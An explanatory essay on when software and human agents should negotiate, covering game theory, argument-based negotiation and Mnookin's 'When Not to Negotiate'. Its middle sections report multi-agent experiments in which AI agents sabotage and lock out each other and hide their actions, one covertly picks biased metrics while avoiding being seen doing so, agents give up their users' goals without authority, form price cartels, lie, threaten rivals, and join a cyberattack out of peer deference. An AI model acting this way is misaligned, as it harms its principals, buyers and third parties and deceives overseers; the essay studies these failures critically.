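# Negotiating a conflict between agents instead of choosing a best action, and when to stop

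## Choosing the best action and negotiating compared

Negotiation is dialogue in which agents with conflicting aims look for an arrangement that each accepts. An agent is anything that has aims and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a state, or a computer program working for someone. Agents in conflict can also act without dialogue. Each then takes its options as given, estimates what the other side will do, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, developed largely around this kind of choice. One of its older findings is that all the agents can choose correctly and still end up badly off.

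Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, distinguishes managing a conflict from resolving it. An agent manages a conflict when it chooses the best action and leaves the conflict in place. To resolve the conflict, it has to end it by changing somebody's mind, possibly its own.

### Two agents and one cluster

Suppose two software agents, A and B, each have a large job to run tonight, but there is only one computing cluster. Each can take the cluster or yield, and they choose at the same time without communicating. An agent that yields runs a smaller version of its job on its own machine, which is worth 2 to it whatever the other does. An agent that has the cluster to itself gets 10. If both take the cluster, their jobs crash each other and both agents get 0.

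| | B takes | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A takes | A 0, B 0 | A 10, B 2 |
| A yields | A 2, B 10 | A 2, B 2 |

These numbers are payoffs: they express how much an agent wants each outcome. They do more than rank the outcomes. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used a scale on which a gamble is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances, so an agent that values one car at 10 and another at 4 values a coin toss between them at 7. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, and one agent's 10 therefore need not mean the same as another's. (The cluster example does add the two agents' payoffs together further on, so let both count in thousands of dollars.)

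A's best action depends on what A expects B to do. A should take the cluster and get 10 if B is sure to yield, but should yield and get 2 if B is sure to take it. If A is unsure, the expected value of taking is 10 times the probability that B yields, so taking beats yielding whenever A puts that probability above 0.2. B's best action depends on A in the same way.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy maximises its player's payoff while the others stay fixed. The cluster game has two obvious equilibria: A takes and B yields, or B takes and A yields. Either would work, but the agents can't tell which one to play because their situations are identical.

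Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries, which here means one in which A and B behave alike. To find it, let each agent take the cluster with probability *p*. An agent will randomise only if taking and yielding have the same expected payoff, so 10(1 − *p*) = 2 and *p* = 0.8. On average, both agents then take the cluster on 64 nights out of 100 and wreck each other's jobs. Exactly one takes it on 32 nights, and it stands idle on the other 4. Each agent's expected payoff is 2, the same as if the cluster had never existed, yet neither could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

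### What a deal has to beat

If A and B can talk, what they might agree on depends on what each would get without an agreement, which is its outside option. Negotiation researchers call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". For A and B it is the guessing game just described, worth 2 to each. The outside option sets the reservation value, the worst terms an agent should accept, so A should turn down any deal worth less than 2 to it.

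*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models bargain over cases from business-school courses, defines the remaining terms using *u*, the value of a deal to an agent, and *b*, the value of the agent's outside option. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals for which *u* is greater than *b* for every agent, and it may be empty. An agent's surplus is *u* − *b*, and the agents' surpluses add up to the "total pie".

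A coin toss for the cluster lies inside the zone. The winner takes the cluster and the loser yields, so each agent expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. Nobody has to enforce the result, because once B has lost and expects A to take the cluster, B gets 2 by yielding and 0 by trying to take it too. The simpler deal, in which A takes the cluster and B yields without a toss, gives B no reason to agree, because B's payoff of 2 is no more than its outside option.

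Many other deals lie in the zone, such as a coin weighted in A's favour. In his bargaining paper, Nash tried to work out which deal two rational agents would settle on. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines the problem by the set of feasible payoff pairs and the point that the players get if they fail to agree. Nash imposed three conditions on the answer. No other feasible deal may be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the two must gain equally. And removing deals that the bargainers would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains over no agreement meets all three conditions. For the fair coin that product is 4 × 4 = 16. A coin that favours A three times in four gives expected payoffs of 8 and 4, gains of 6 and 2, and a product of 12, so the fair coin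 is preferred. Nash says explicitly that a fair bargain may consist of a lottery in which only one party benefits in the end.

This comparison depends on the outside option, which an agent has to estimate and can easily get wrong. Suppose that A and B each think there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will back down. Taking the cluster then looks worth 7 to each of them, more than the 6 from the coin toss. Neither sees that there is a zone of possible agreement, so both refuse the coin toss, take the cluster and get 0.

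### What talk can do

The coin toss is an example of coordination. The agents use it to pick between two outcomes that were already in the table, because they lacked only a shared signal for which one to play. They don't need to persuade each other or exchange information about anyone's job.

Talk can also change what an agent believes or wants. Suppose B mentions in passing that the owners of A's dataset will publish a corrected version in the morning. A run tonight is now nearly worthless to A, so the value to A of having the cluster alone falls from 10 to 1. A yields, since 2 is better than 1 or 0, and B takes the cluster. They made no deal, and the outcome was again one of the original four, but the conflict is gone because A no longer aims to run its job tonight.

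This is the case that interested Galliers most. In her theory a conflict is a pattern of mental states: two agents hold incompatible attitudes towards some proposition, and at least one of them has the goal of changing the other's. Because utterances alter mental states, they can alter the pattern. Her everyday example is an agent who wants to have lunch with a second agent who has other plans. The first can give up the idea, or she can offer a favourite restaurant, so that the second comes to prefer lunch. The second agent remains free to refuse, and a speaker never has more than partial control over what her words bring about. Nor did Galliers assume that speakers are sincere. One of the two dialogues on which she tested the theory is the scene in *Othello* in which Iago turns Othello against his wife, a reminder that changing a mind and changing it for good reasons are separate matters.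 (Researchers call dialogue in which agents trade reasons as well as offers argument-based negotiation.)

Negotiating can also reveal options that nobody had listed. When A and B compare deadlines, they find that A's results are due at midnight, B's are due at eight in the morning, and neither job needs the whole night. A can therefore run first and B can follow. A gets its full 10, and B gets 9 because it has to wait. Both do much better than with the coin, and the product of gains rises from 16 to 56.

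Zhu and colleagues distinguish claiming value, which means getting a larger share of the pie, from creating it, which means making the pie bigger. Haggling over the weighting of the coin only claims value, since the payoffs add up to 12 and the pie stays at 8 however the agents weight it. Running the jobs in sequence raises the total to 19 and the pie to 15. It also gives the two overconfident agents from earlier in the example a deal they both prefer to a grab, because they get 10 and 9 and each expected only 7 from a grab.

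In a real conversation these effects overlap. A had to learn something about B's deadline before either could think of a schedule. The effects are still worth distinguishing because they require different abilities. For example, an agent can be able to toss a coin but never think to ask what the other job is for.

### Is talking just another action?

A game theorist will object that negotiating is still choosing a best action. On this view, "propose a coin toss" and "ask about the deadline" are actions, just like "take" and "yield", and an agent should do whichever has the highest expected payoff. Nash took this approach in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a research paper for the RAND Corporation. He derived his solution a second time by modelling the steps of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player simply picks a strategy. Economists have continued this work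 since.

The objection applies even to discoveries that the agent cannot foresee. Suppose A thinks a conversation has a one in three chance of turning up an arrangement worth 9 to A, and that otherwise the two will toss a coin, which is worth 6 to A on average. The expected value of talking is then 7, minus whatever A loses by having the conversation. A can calculate this without knowing what the arrangement might be.

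Galliers accepts much of this objection. She calls dialogue a game of strategy, and her agents choose what to say by considering which mental state they want to produce in the hearer, whether they will succeed, and whether the hearer's next move will suit them. The objection is formally right, because anything an agent might say can be put in the table as an action.

An agent can only choose to run the jobs in sequence if somebody has put that option on its list. If the list reads "take, yield", the agent will keep crashing even though it computes 0.8 correctly every night. It can't find the better deal by studying the table harder, because the deadlines are not in the table. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), the published account of the same subject, treats the players' alternatives as "abstract objects without special qualities" and regards what they actually are as inessential.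 That is reasonable for Nash's purpose, since only the payoffs matter once every strategy is on the list. But discovering that the jobs can run in sequence requires going back to what "taking the cluster" meant and noticing that it never had to mean all night. An agent can add an entry that reads "talk and see what comes up", but it has to estimate the value of that entry from experience with other conversations.

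Nash's example shows how much information his method assumes. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Both know what every object is worth to each of them. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat, for gains of 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. There are 512 ways to divide the nine objects between two people, and the method picks one of them. Neither man has anything to learn from the other, so they have no need to talk. In the scenarios of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, each side's payoffs and outside option are private, as they usually are in life.

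Writing out the full list is also much harder than the objection suggests. Galliers tried metagame analysis, in which a player chooses among policies for responding to the other player's choice. With two basic actions, there are 4 such policies for one player, 16 for the other once she responds to those, and 65,536 at the next round. Galliers applied the method to the *Othello* scene and then dropped it, partly because of the computing effort and partly because games assume clear and consistent goals, while the parties to a real conflict have many goals, which may shift as they talk. The second problem is harder for the game theorist, because an expected payoff depends on stable wants, and persuasion changes them. It would be coherent to make an agent judge a conversation by the wants it has beforehand, but once A has heard about the corrected dataset, it would hardly want to keep its old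 valuation of the cluster.

The remaining difference is that an agent choosing a best action takes the options, beliefs and aims as given, while an agent that negotiates treats them all as open to revision. Negotiating takes time and effort, and the result will not always justify them. Galliers did not think that negotiation should replace choosing a best action. She wrote that some conflicts will resist any amount of talk and that communication sometimes breaks down, and that the agents then have to act.

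### How the two approaches came apart

In papers published in 1950 and 1951, Nash developed separate theories of bargaining and non-cooperative games, neither of which included an actual exchange of information. For non-cooperative games, he assumed that each player acts alone, without collaborating or communicating. For bargaining, he allowed the players to agree but assumed that they were equally skilled and already knew each other's preferences.

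By the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers were building systems in which several programs shared a task, and they mostly designed the programs to help each other on request. In one early system that Galliers describes, two programs named John and Mary make plans by conversation. John announces a goal, asks for Mary's cooperation, and gets it. In 1985 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth named this expectation of help the "benevolent agent assumption" and pointed out that it would fail for machines working for different people. An automated secretary arranging a meeting, for example, has to protect its own boss's interests. Rosenschein proposed using game theory, with each agent choosing its best action in view of the conflict.

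Galliers, who finished her doctorate at the Open University in 1988, started from the same complaint but took the opposite approach. She borrowed from the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser the idea that conflict helps a group stay together and adapt if people express it and work through it. She wrote a specification in formal logic and tried it on the record of a real trade-union negotiation among electricians, as well as on Shakespeare. The thesis shows that one can define the resolution of a conflict precisely enough for a machine, but she built no working program, so it leaves open how often negotiating would be worthwhile.

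During the 1990s the two lines of research drew closer. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein used Nash's bargaining problem as a basis for designing rules by which machines with different owners could reach deals. In one of their examples, a couple has one car. Each spouse's best plan, considered alone, is to drive to work, but they can't carry out both plans. The husband can instead drop his wife at her office and drive on, with some extra effort on his part. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied which deals of this sort exist and what properties they have, and stated that they were not examining how agents would find them.

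*Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues, 1999) describes agents that do something very like what A and B did with their deadlines. The agents exchange information about their plans, detect where the plans conflict, and then negotiate commitments. An agent might commit to staying off a resource during a certain interval, as B did by promising to leave the cluster alone until midnight, or to finishing a task by a certain time, as A did by promising to be done by then. If no such schedule satisfies the agents, the paper suggests that they move the discussion up a level and renegotiate their goals or how they score them.

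## Deciding whether to open talks

Before proposing talks, an agent should find out what the conflict is about, whether talking would serve it better than avoiding the conflict, and whether it has the right to bargain over the matter. It makes sense to answer these questions in order, because a single message can reveal that there is nothing to negotiate, and an agent that can run its job elsewhere doesn't need to work out what it may concede.

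### What the conflict is about

A and B, the two software agents sharing one computing cluster, had a conflict over a resource. Karunatillake and Jennings, in *Is it worth arguing?*, distinguish physical conflicts like this one from knowledge conflicts, in which agents hold contradictory beliefs. Agents can also have incompatible goals, as when two owners want the same program changed in different ways. Sometimes an agent misreads another's aims and defends itself against an attack that isn't happening.

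What the agents need to discuss depends on the cause of the conflict. If they are competing for a resource, the useful questions are how much of it the other agent needs and by when. If they disagree about facts, they need evidence. If their goals conflict, they usually need to consult the people who set those goals. If one agent has misread the other, an explanation may be enough.

Conflicts over resources can do a lot of damage even without any misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research post, describes agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A schedule for using the system would probably have helped these agents more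 than discussing their motives.

Anthropic also set up a conflict in which the agents did misread each other. Three copies of the same model each worked on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer). Anthropic told all three to migrate the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python, but gave each a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each of several Claude models. The idea came from something the company had seen in real use.

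Each model was only following an instruction, but all of them soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and disguised some of what they were doing, and their methods grew more aggressive.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent refused to take further part. A truce required all three agents to agree on a way out, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

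With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98 per cent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens left unresolved for each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to whether a model considers what the others are trying to do. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that they were dealing with conflicting instructions, not hostility. They apologised in notes left in the shared project, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

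The 98 per cent figure counts how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the three agents reached a truce. In a company's live system, the lockout could do damage well before the agent apologised. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating, and that it can take forceful action sooner. When one copy of Mythos Preview was considering whether to lock the others out, it described the idea as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". In the passage that Anthropic quotes, it compares this only with an endless fight and does not mention writing to the colleagues.

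Writing early would have been best. Once one agent has sabotaged another out of mistaken suspicion, the second is right to suspect the first, and an explanation has to overcome real evidence of bad intent.

The misreading also hid a real conflict of goals. Three people each wanted the same backend in a different language, and they still did after their agents agreed to a truce. A truce therefore ends the fight without completing the task of every principal (the person or organisation an agent works for). If all three agents stand down, they complete none of the tasks.

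Copies of one model may also agree to a truce more easily than agents running different models, because they tend to find the same things reasonable. Anthropic reports that its agents are very alike. In another experiment, 18 out of 30 gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. But this similarity does not always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents could talk, yet they still settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Anthropic expects more variety from agents with different backgrounds. The migration experiment never mixed models, so it is unclear how much of the 98 per cent depends on the agents being alike.

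### Whether talking is worth its cost

A real conflict may still not be worth negotiating. Wagner and colleagues point out that agents can resolve some conflicts without communicating, by following a convention such as "the agent on the right goes first" or "the agent with the fewest commitments changes its plan". With such a convention, A and B would not have had to guess.

An agent can also avoid the conflict. The earlier conversation was worth 7 to A before costs, with a one in three chance of an arrangement worth 9. Suppose A can rent time on another cluster for 2.5, but only if it books at once. A full run is worth 10, so renting leaves A with 7.5, and A should rent even if talking is free. If the rental offer instead stays open all evening, A can talk first and rent if nothing better turns up. This gives it 9 one time in three and 7.5 otherwise, or 8 on average. Talking first is then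 better if it costs A less than 0.5.

Karunatillake and Jennings noticed that researchers studying argument between agents had mostly skipped this comparison, assuming that the agents would argue and studying how they should do it. The two built a simulation at the University of Southampton to find out when arguing beats the alternatives.

The simulated society has 75 agents, 25 with each of three skills. Every agent has a task of 50 actions in a fixed order, one per time slot, and each action needs one of the skills. No agent has all the skills, so each has to buy services from others. A completed task earns about £10,000 on average, less a penalty for each slot it runs late (£50 a slot for a £10,000 task). Conflicts arise over price and because a seller can work for only one buyer at a time.

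An agent that needs a service can deal with a conflict in three ways:

- It can argue. The buyer makes an offer, and a seller that rejects it gives a reason, either that it has no free time in that slot or that the price is below a certain minimum. The seller may also suggest other slots. The buyer then uses this information in its next offer.
- It can evade the conflict by making one offer, at the highest price it can afford, and going to another seller if the answer is no.
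- It can re-plan, which means putting the action off to the next slot and accepting the delay.

Karunatillake and Jennings combined these into six strategies, all of which re-plan when everything else fails. They also varied how many sellers of each skill an agent knew, from one to all 25, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

Arguing helped most when agents had few alternatives. With only one known seller per skill, the strategies that included arguing cost the society about £213,000 in late penalties on average, and the strategies that only evaded cost about £394,000. The gap narrowed as agents got to know more sellers. Somewhere between four and six sellers per skill, always evading overtook always arguing. These are the results for agents that knew all 25:

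| Strategy | Total penalties (£) | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try one seller, evading | 254,634 | 14,398 |
| Try one seller, arguing | 216,523 | 21,473 |
| Try every seller, always evading | 21,689 | 33,837 |
| Evade, and argue only with the last seller | 15,801 | 28,500 |
| Argue with the first seller, then evade | 14,874 | 38,608 |
| Try every seller, always arguing | 24,919 | 51,425 |

Always arguing was the worst of the four strategies that tried every seller, on both measures, because sellers could drop an agreement without paying anything. Buyers who argued got low prices, then lost the seller when another buyer argued its way to a slightly higher price. Buyers who evaded had offered their highest price at the start, so their agreements held.

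Karunatillake and Jennings prefer evading first and arguing as a last resort. Whether this is better than arguing first depends on what a message costs, which the simulation doesn't fix. Arguing first saves the society £927 in penalties but takes 10,107 more messages, so it is better if a message costs less than about nine pence. A message between programs costs almost nothing, but one that a busy person has to read can easily cost more than nine pence. Choosing between arguing with the last seller and never arguing is easier, because arguing with the last seller led to lower penalties and used fewer messages.

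The design leaves out lying, repeated dealings and incomplete knowledge of one's own tasks, all of which matter elsewhere. Its main measure is penalties across the whole society, so it ignores the high prices that evading buyers pay, which are another agent's income. A single self-interested buyer may therefore have more reason to argue than the table suggests. Karunatillake and Jennings say that the success of arguing last may be specific to their scenario. In later work, Karunatillake again found that agents do better when they argue selectively rather than exhaustively, and also that arguing early in an interaction is more efficient than arguing late. The two findings are compatible if an agent is slow to start an argument but gives its reasons promptly once it has started.

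Negotiating has drawbacks beyond the time and messages it takes. *When Not to Negotiate* (Mnookin, 2003) lists several from negotiation between people. Mnookin, a law professor who has spent much of his career on why negotiations fail when a deal would have benefited both sides, complains that people in his field seldom consider the drawbacks of negotiating. A department store with some 10,000 sales a day fixes its prices because haggling would mean training staff and designing bonuses for good hagglers. Talking also gives the other side information it can use later, whether or not there is a deal. For example, a less friendly B could have used A's midnight deadline to put pressure on A.

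Opening talks can also do harm that an agent will miss if it looks only at the likely terms of a deal. People may take a willingness to settle as an admission of guilt. When the tobacco company Liggett negotiated separately with a plaintiff, it broke up a coalition of companies that had fought every such claim for years, and many lawsuits and settlements followed. In May 1940, Winston Churchill refused talks with Mussolini, and through him with Hitler. One of his main reasons was that negotiating at all could ruin British morale, which the country would need if the talks failed.

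Mnookin notes that negotiating can make sense even with little hope of a deal, because a party that has tried peaceful means first has a better claim to use force.

### Whether the matter is the agent's to bargain over

In several episodes of the migration experiment, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a tournament in which they would compare how well the application performed in each language, and the winner would keep the codebase. The agent working on Rust privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, giving up on what their users had asked for.

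The race was an impressive way to end the fight, but nobody had authorised the agents to let a race decide the language. The person who wanted TypeScript may have had a team that knew nothing else, and may not have cared about speed. Even if an agent works out a reservation value for its principal and accepts only deals that beat it, it can still exceed its mandate, because the principal may never have agreed to negotiate the matter.

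A mandate limits what the agents may discuss, but it rarely rules out talking altogether. Mnookin's example is an orthodox Jewish employee who negotiates the terms of her job but will not discuss working on the Sabbath. The three migration agents could have agreed, within their mandates, to stop the sabotage, restore each other's access and report the clash. The choice of language was for their principals, so the agents should have referred it to a human.

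Training agents simply to give way more readily would be a mistake. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a cyberattack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents, some of which reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training in which agents take orders from a coordinating agent contributed to this by making them more inclined to defer to other agents. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks that strong deference to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely. If an agent will drop its user's instruction for the sake of peace with two other agents, it might also drop it to join them in something worse.

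The other side also has a mandate, which may be too narrow to settle the dispute. Mnookin describes a property developer who wants to build a small shopping centre in a residential area and would gladly compensate the neighbours who threaten to sue. But if no organisation can bind all of them, any neighbour who dislikes the deal can still go to court. Negotiating with the rest could cost her a lot of money without preventing a lawsuit.

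Bad faith raises the same problem, except that the other party could keep the agreement but doesn't intend to. If A runs its job first and promises to finish by midnight, B has to rely on that promise unless the cluster's software stops A's job on time. Mnookin therefore asks whether a deal would be enforceable as well as whether the partner is trustworthy, and enforcement can make up for a lack of trust.

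An agent also needs to notice when it is being lied to, and Anthropic's models vary in how well they do this. In one experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on overlapping reports from four scouts, without being told that any might be unreliable, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. An agent that performs this badly has reason to insist on terms it can check.

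A deal can be sound in itself and still be unwise because it rewards a threat. Suppose the cluster is A's for the night, and B threatens to crash A's job unless A pays it 3. If A pays, it keeps 7 of its 10. If it refuses and retreats to its own machine, it gets 2. Paying is better if only tonight matters, since A loses 3 instead of 8. But if two other agents hear about the payment and make the same demand on later nights, paying all three will take 9 from A, more than it would have lost by refusing B. Governments that refuse to negotiate with hostage-takers reason this way. By Mnookin's account, President Reagan did too when he dismissed 11,400 striking air traffic controllers in 1981 instead of bargaining with them.

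Mnookin treats this as one drawback of negotiating among several. He asks a party to consider both sides' interests, each side's alternatives to negotiating, whether some deal would be better for both than those alternatives, whether the other side is reliable, what drawbacks the talks would have, and what is legitimate and moral. He then applies these questions to two decisions by President George W. Bush and reaches opposite conclusions.

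After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden and close the training camps in Afghanistan. The Taliban's leader proposed negotiations and Bush refused. Mnookin thinks he was right. The United States had negotiated with the Taliban and pressured them over the same demands since 1998, without result. The Taliban probably could not deliver what they promised, and the United States had a strong military alternative with wide support. Talks would also have undermined the United States' warning that it would hold the Taliban responsible for al-Qaeda's acts.

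North Korea had secretly broken a 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear programme, and in 2002 it asked for direct talks. Bush refused again. Mnookin grants that talks would reward misconduct, encourage other states to try nuclear blackmail and mean doing business with a brutal government that had broken its word. He thinks the United States should have talked anyway, because its alternatives were so bad. By American intelligence estimates, a North Korean attack on Seoul could cause up to a million casualties, and North Korea was already about as isolated as a country can be. A deal was also easy to imagine. North Korea would freeze the programme in exchange for aid, recognition and an American promise not to attack, and experts believed outsiders could verify a freeze. The United States demanded that North Korea verifiably dismantle the programme before any talks, which made little sense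 to him because only talks could establish how to verify the dismantling.

The moral objections to talking were serious in both cases. The decision depended mostly on the outside option, and Mnookin does not treat any single drawback of talking as decisive.

Mnookin ends with a presumption in favour of negotiating that good reasons can rebut. He supports it by suggesting that people in a dispute may exaggerate the drawbacks of talking and underrate the benefits, though he leaves this for others to investigate. He later wrote a book on the subject, and Harvard Law School's article about the book, *Bargaining with the Devil*, names some of the habits of mind he blames, such as tribalism and dehumanising the enemy. The Claude models that took each other for saboteurs made a similar error without any history of grievance, which is some reason to apply the presumption to software agents too.

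Smyth (2010), in *Thoughts prompted by Mnookin’s Bargaining with the Devil*, wants a stronger presumption in favor of talks, particularly where the alternative is violence. He objects that Mnookin's list of coercive alternatives groups lawsuits and strikes with armed force, which needs a much stronger justification. He also doubts that careful calculation always gives the right answer. When Nelson Mandela approached the South African government from prison, hardly anyone thought that the white minority would soon accept majority rule, and a sober estimate of the odds would have given him little reason to try. One success against the odds doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but it does suggest that an agent should be wary of a low estimate when the only way to test it is to talk.

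The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people must avoid some compromises "come what may". He calls these rotten compromises, and according to a review in Commonweal, he defines them as agreements that establish or maintain regimes of cruelty and humiliation. According to The Key Reporter's review, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, he rules them out because such a regime attacks the idea of a shared humanity, on which morality rests. He still accepts that a peace can be justified without being just, as John Gray emphasises in the New York Review of Books. Margalit developed this view in lectures at Stanford, published as *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), and presented it again in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009).

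Mnookin and Margalit mostly address different questions, so they disagree less than it may seem. Mnookin asks whether to enter a negotiation, and Margalit asks which agreements nobody may sign. A government could follow both by talking to a cruel regime but refusing any terms that would help the cruelty continue. The two conflict when the only achievable deal is a rotten one and the alternative is a terrible war, because Mnookin would still weigh the harms of each, while Margalit rules out the deal in advance. They can also conflict when the talks themselves strengthen the regime by granting it recognition.

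Margalit's rule has no exceptions, so it needs a precise boundary, but its boundary is not entirely precise. According to the Commonweal review, he ranks inhuman regimes, and considers a compromise with Stalin's Soviet Union more acceptable than one with Hitler's Germany because the Nazis excluded some human beings from moral consideration altogether. In a case Smyth takes from Mnookin's book, Rudolf Kasztner bargained with Adolf Eichmann in Nazi-occupied Hungary to save some Jewish lives when the alternative was to save none. Smyth finds it hard to believe that refusing would have improved anyone's chances. Whether such a bargain helps maintain the regime or only rescues some of its victims depends on details that Margalit's definition leaves open.

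Most bad agreements are not nearly bad enough to fit Margalit's category, but many harm people who took no part in the talks. Smyth mentions that Mnookin, in a final note to his book, considers a deal in which the Taliban would guarantee American security in return for freedom to apply strict Islamic law. Afghan women would suffer much of the harm and have no part in the negotiations. Menkel-Meadow records the complaint that when settlements are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the parties have done justice to the other people affected.

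Anthropic's pricing experiment is a clear example of a successful negotiation with a bad result. It used a Bertrand game, a standard model of competition in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. If the sellers have equal costs, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price falls towards cost. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents identical wholesale prices and told each to maximise its own profit. Some groups also had a private channel, and the agents in those groups began to collude almost at once. In round 1, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

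These talks were excellent for the sellers but harmed the buyers. The agents quickly recognised a common interest and found a deal that beat every seller's outside option. A price floor even fit their instructions to maximise profit, though a law-abiding principal would hardly have authorised a cartel. Suppose that competition would have brought the price down to 11 and the agents kept it at 14. Each sale would then transfer 3 from a buyer to a seller, and anyone willing to pay only 12 would go without. When A and B decided to run their jobs one after the other, by contrast, their gains came from better use of the cluster and left nobody else worse off. An agent can tell the two cases apart by asking where the gains come from, provided that it counts people outside the conversation.

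Refusing to talk would not have been enough to protect the buyers. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. An agent that wants to stay out of a cartel therefore has to avoid coordinating through its prices as well as its messages.

Training agents to stand up for themselves can make this harder. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, it began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8.

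## Exchanging offers and reasons

The simplest way to negotiate is to take turns proposing deals, without having to give reasons. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer, or leaves. Much haggling works this way, and it often succeeds, but an agent whose offer is refused without explanation has to guess why.

### Offers alone

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over a used chair. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell this one back to the shop for $40. These were their outside options, so any price between $40 and $120 was better for both than no deal, and they had $80 to divide. At the start, each agent knew only its own figure.

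Suppose both agents knew both figures, and every refusal shrank the $80 by a tenth. The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved this kind of game in 1982. Let *x* be the share that an agent can secure when it is its turn to propose. The other agent could refuse and propose next, which would bring it *x* one round later, worth 0.9*x* now. It will therefore accept 0.9*x* and nothing less, so the proposer keeps 1 − 0.9*x*. This must equal *x*, so *x* is 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent. A seller who goes first asks for about $82, and the buyer accepts at once because both can work out where a refusal would lead.

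Real bargainers refuse and concede largely because they don't know each other's limits, so they can learn something from a refusal. Suppose a seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $160, and asks for $110. If buyers accept any price below their limit, a refusal means the limit is under $110, and the seller's average estimate of it falls from $110 to $85.

But buyers can also refuse a price they could afford, in the hope of a better one. Suppose this buyer expects the seller to ask for $85 next, and waiting a round halves whatever the buyer gains. With a limit of $120, it gains $10 by accepting $110 now and half of $35 by waiting, so it refuses. Only a buyer with a limit of at least $135 would accept, so after a refusal the seller can rule out only limits above $135. If waiting reduces the gain by a tenth instead of half, no buyer in the range accepts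 $110, and the seller learns nothing from the refusal. Software agents lose almost nothing by exchanging another message, so their refusals may be especially uninformative.

Concessions can mislead too. In one of the chair negotiations, a seller named Therapist 2.0 asked for $150, then $135, $130, $128 and $126. It could have gone down to $40, but its shrinking concessions suggested that it was close to its limit. The buyer agreed to $126 with a small cushion included and called the price a great compromise, although it could have bought a similar chair from the shop for $6 less.

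### Adding reasons

A buyer may refuse an offer for a chair because the price is over its limit, because it expects a better price, or because it thinks the chair is broken. The seller should lower the price in the first case, wait in the second, and describe the chair's condition in the third. In argument-based negotiation, the seller can ask the buyer why it refused.

*Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the need to exchange reasons with the example of Andy, a student who owes his supervisor a thesis. Cindy, who has just become manager of a project he belongs to, asks him to integrate a piece of software instead. Nobody has told Andy about her new role, so he sees no reason to do what she asks. He also doesn't know that the university will pay a large penalty if the integration is late. Cindy could keep improving her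 offer, but Andy mainly lacks these two facts.

Researchers usually write the rules for such conversations as a dialogue game. The rules list the moves an agent can make, the replies that each move allows, and the ways in which the conversation can end. They also give each agent a public record of its claims, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin. If another agent challenges a claim on the record, its owner has to defend it or take it back. A simple version for A and B, the agents that share a computing cluster, could look like this:

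| Move | What the agent does | Permitted replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Names a deal | Accept, refuse, challenge, propose another deal |
| Refuse | Turns the deal down | Challenge, inform, propose another deal, leave |
| Challenge | Asks for the reason behind a proposal, refusal or claim | Justify, retract |
| Justify | Gives the reason, which goes on the record as a claim | Challenge, inform, retract, propose, accept |
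| Inform | Volunteers a fact, which also goes on the record | Challenge, inform, retract, propose, accept |
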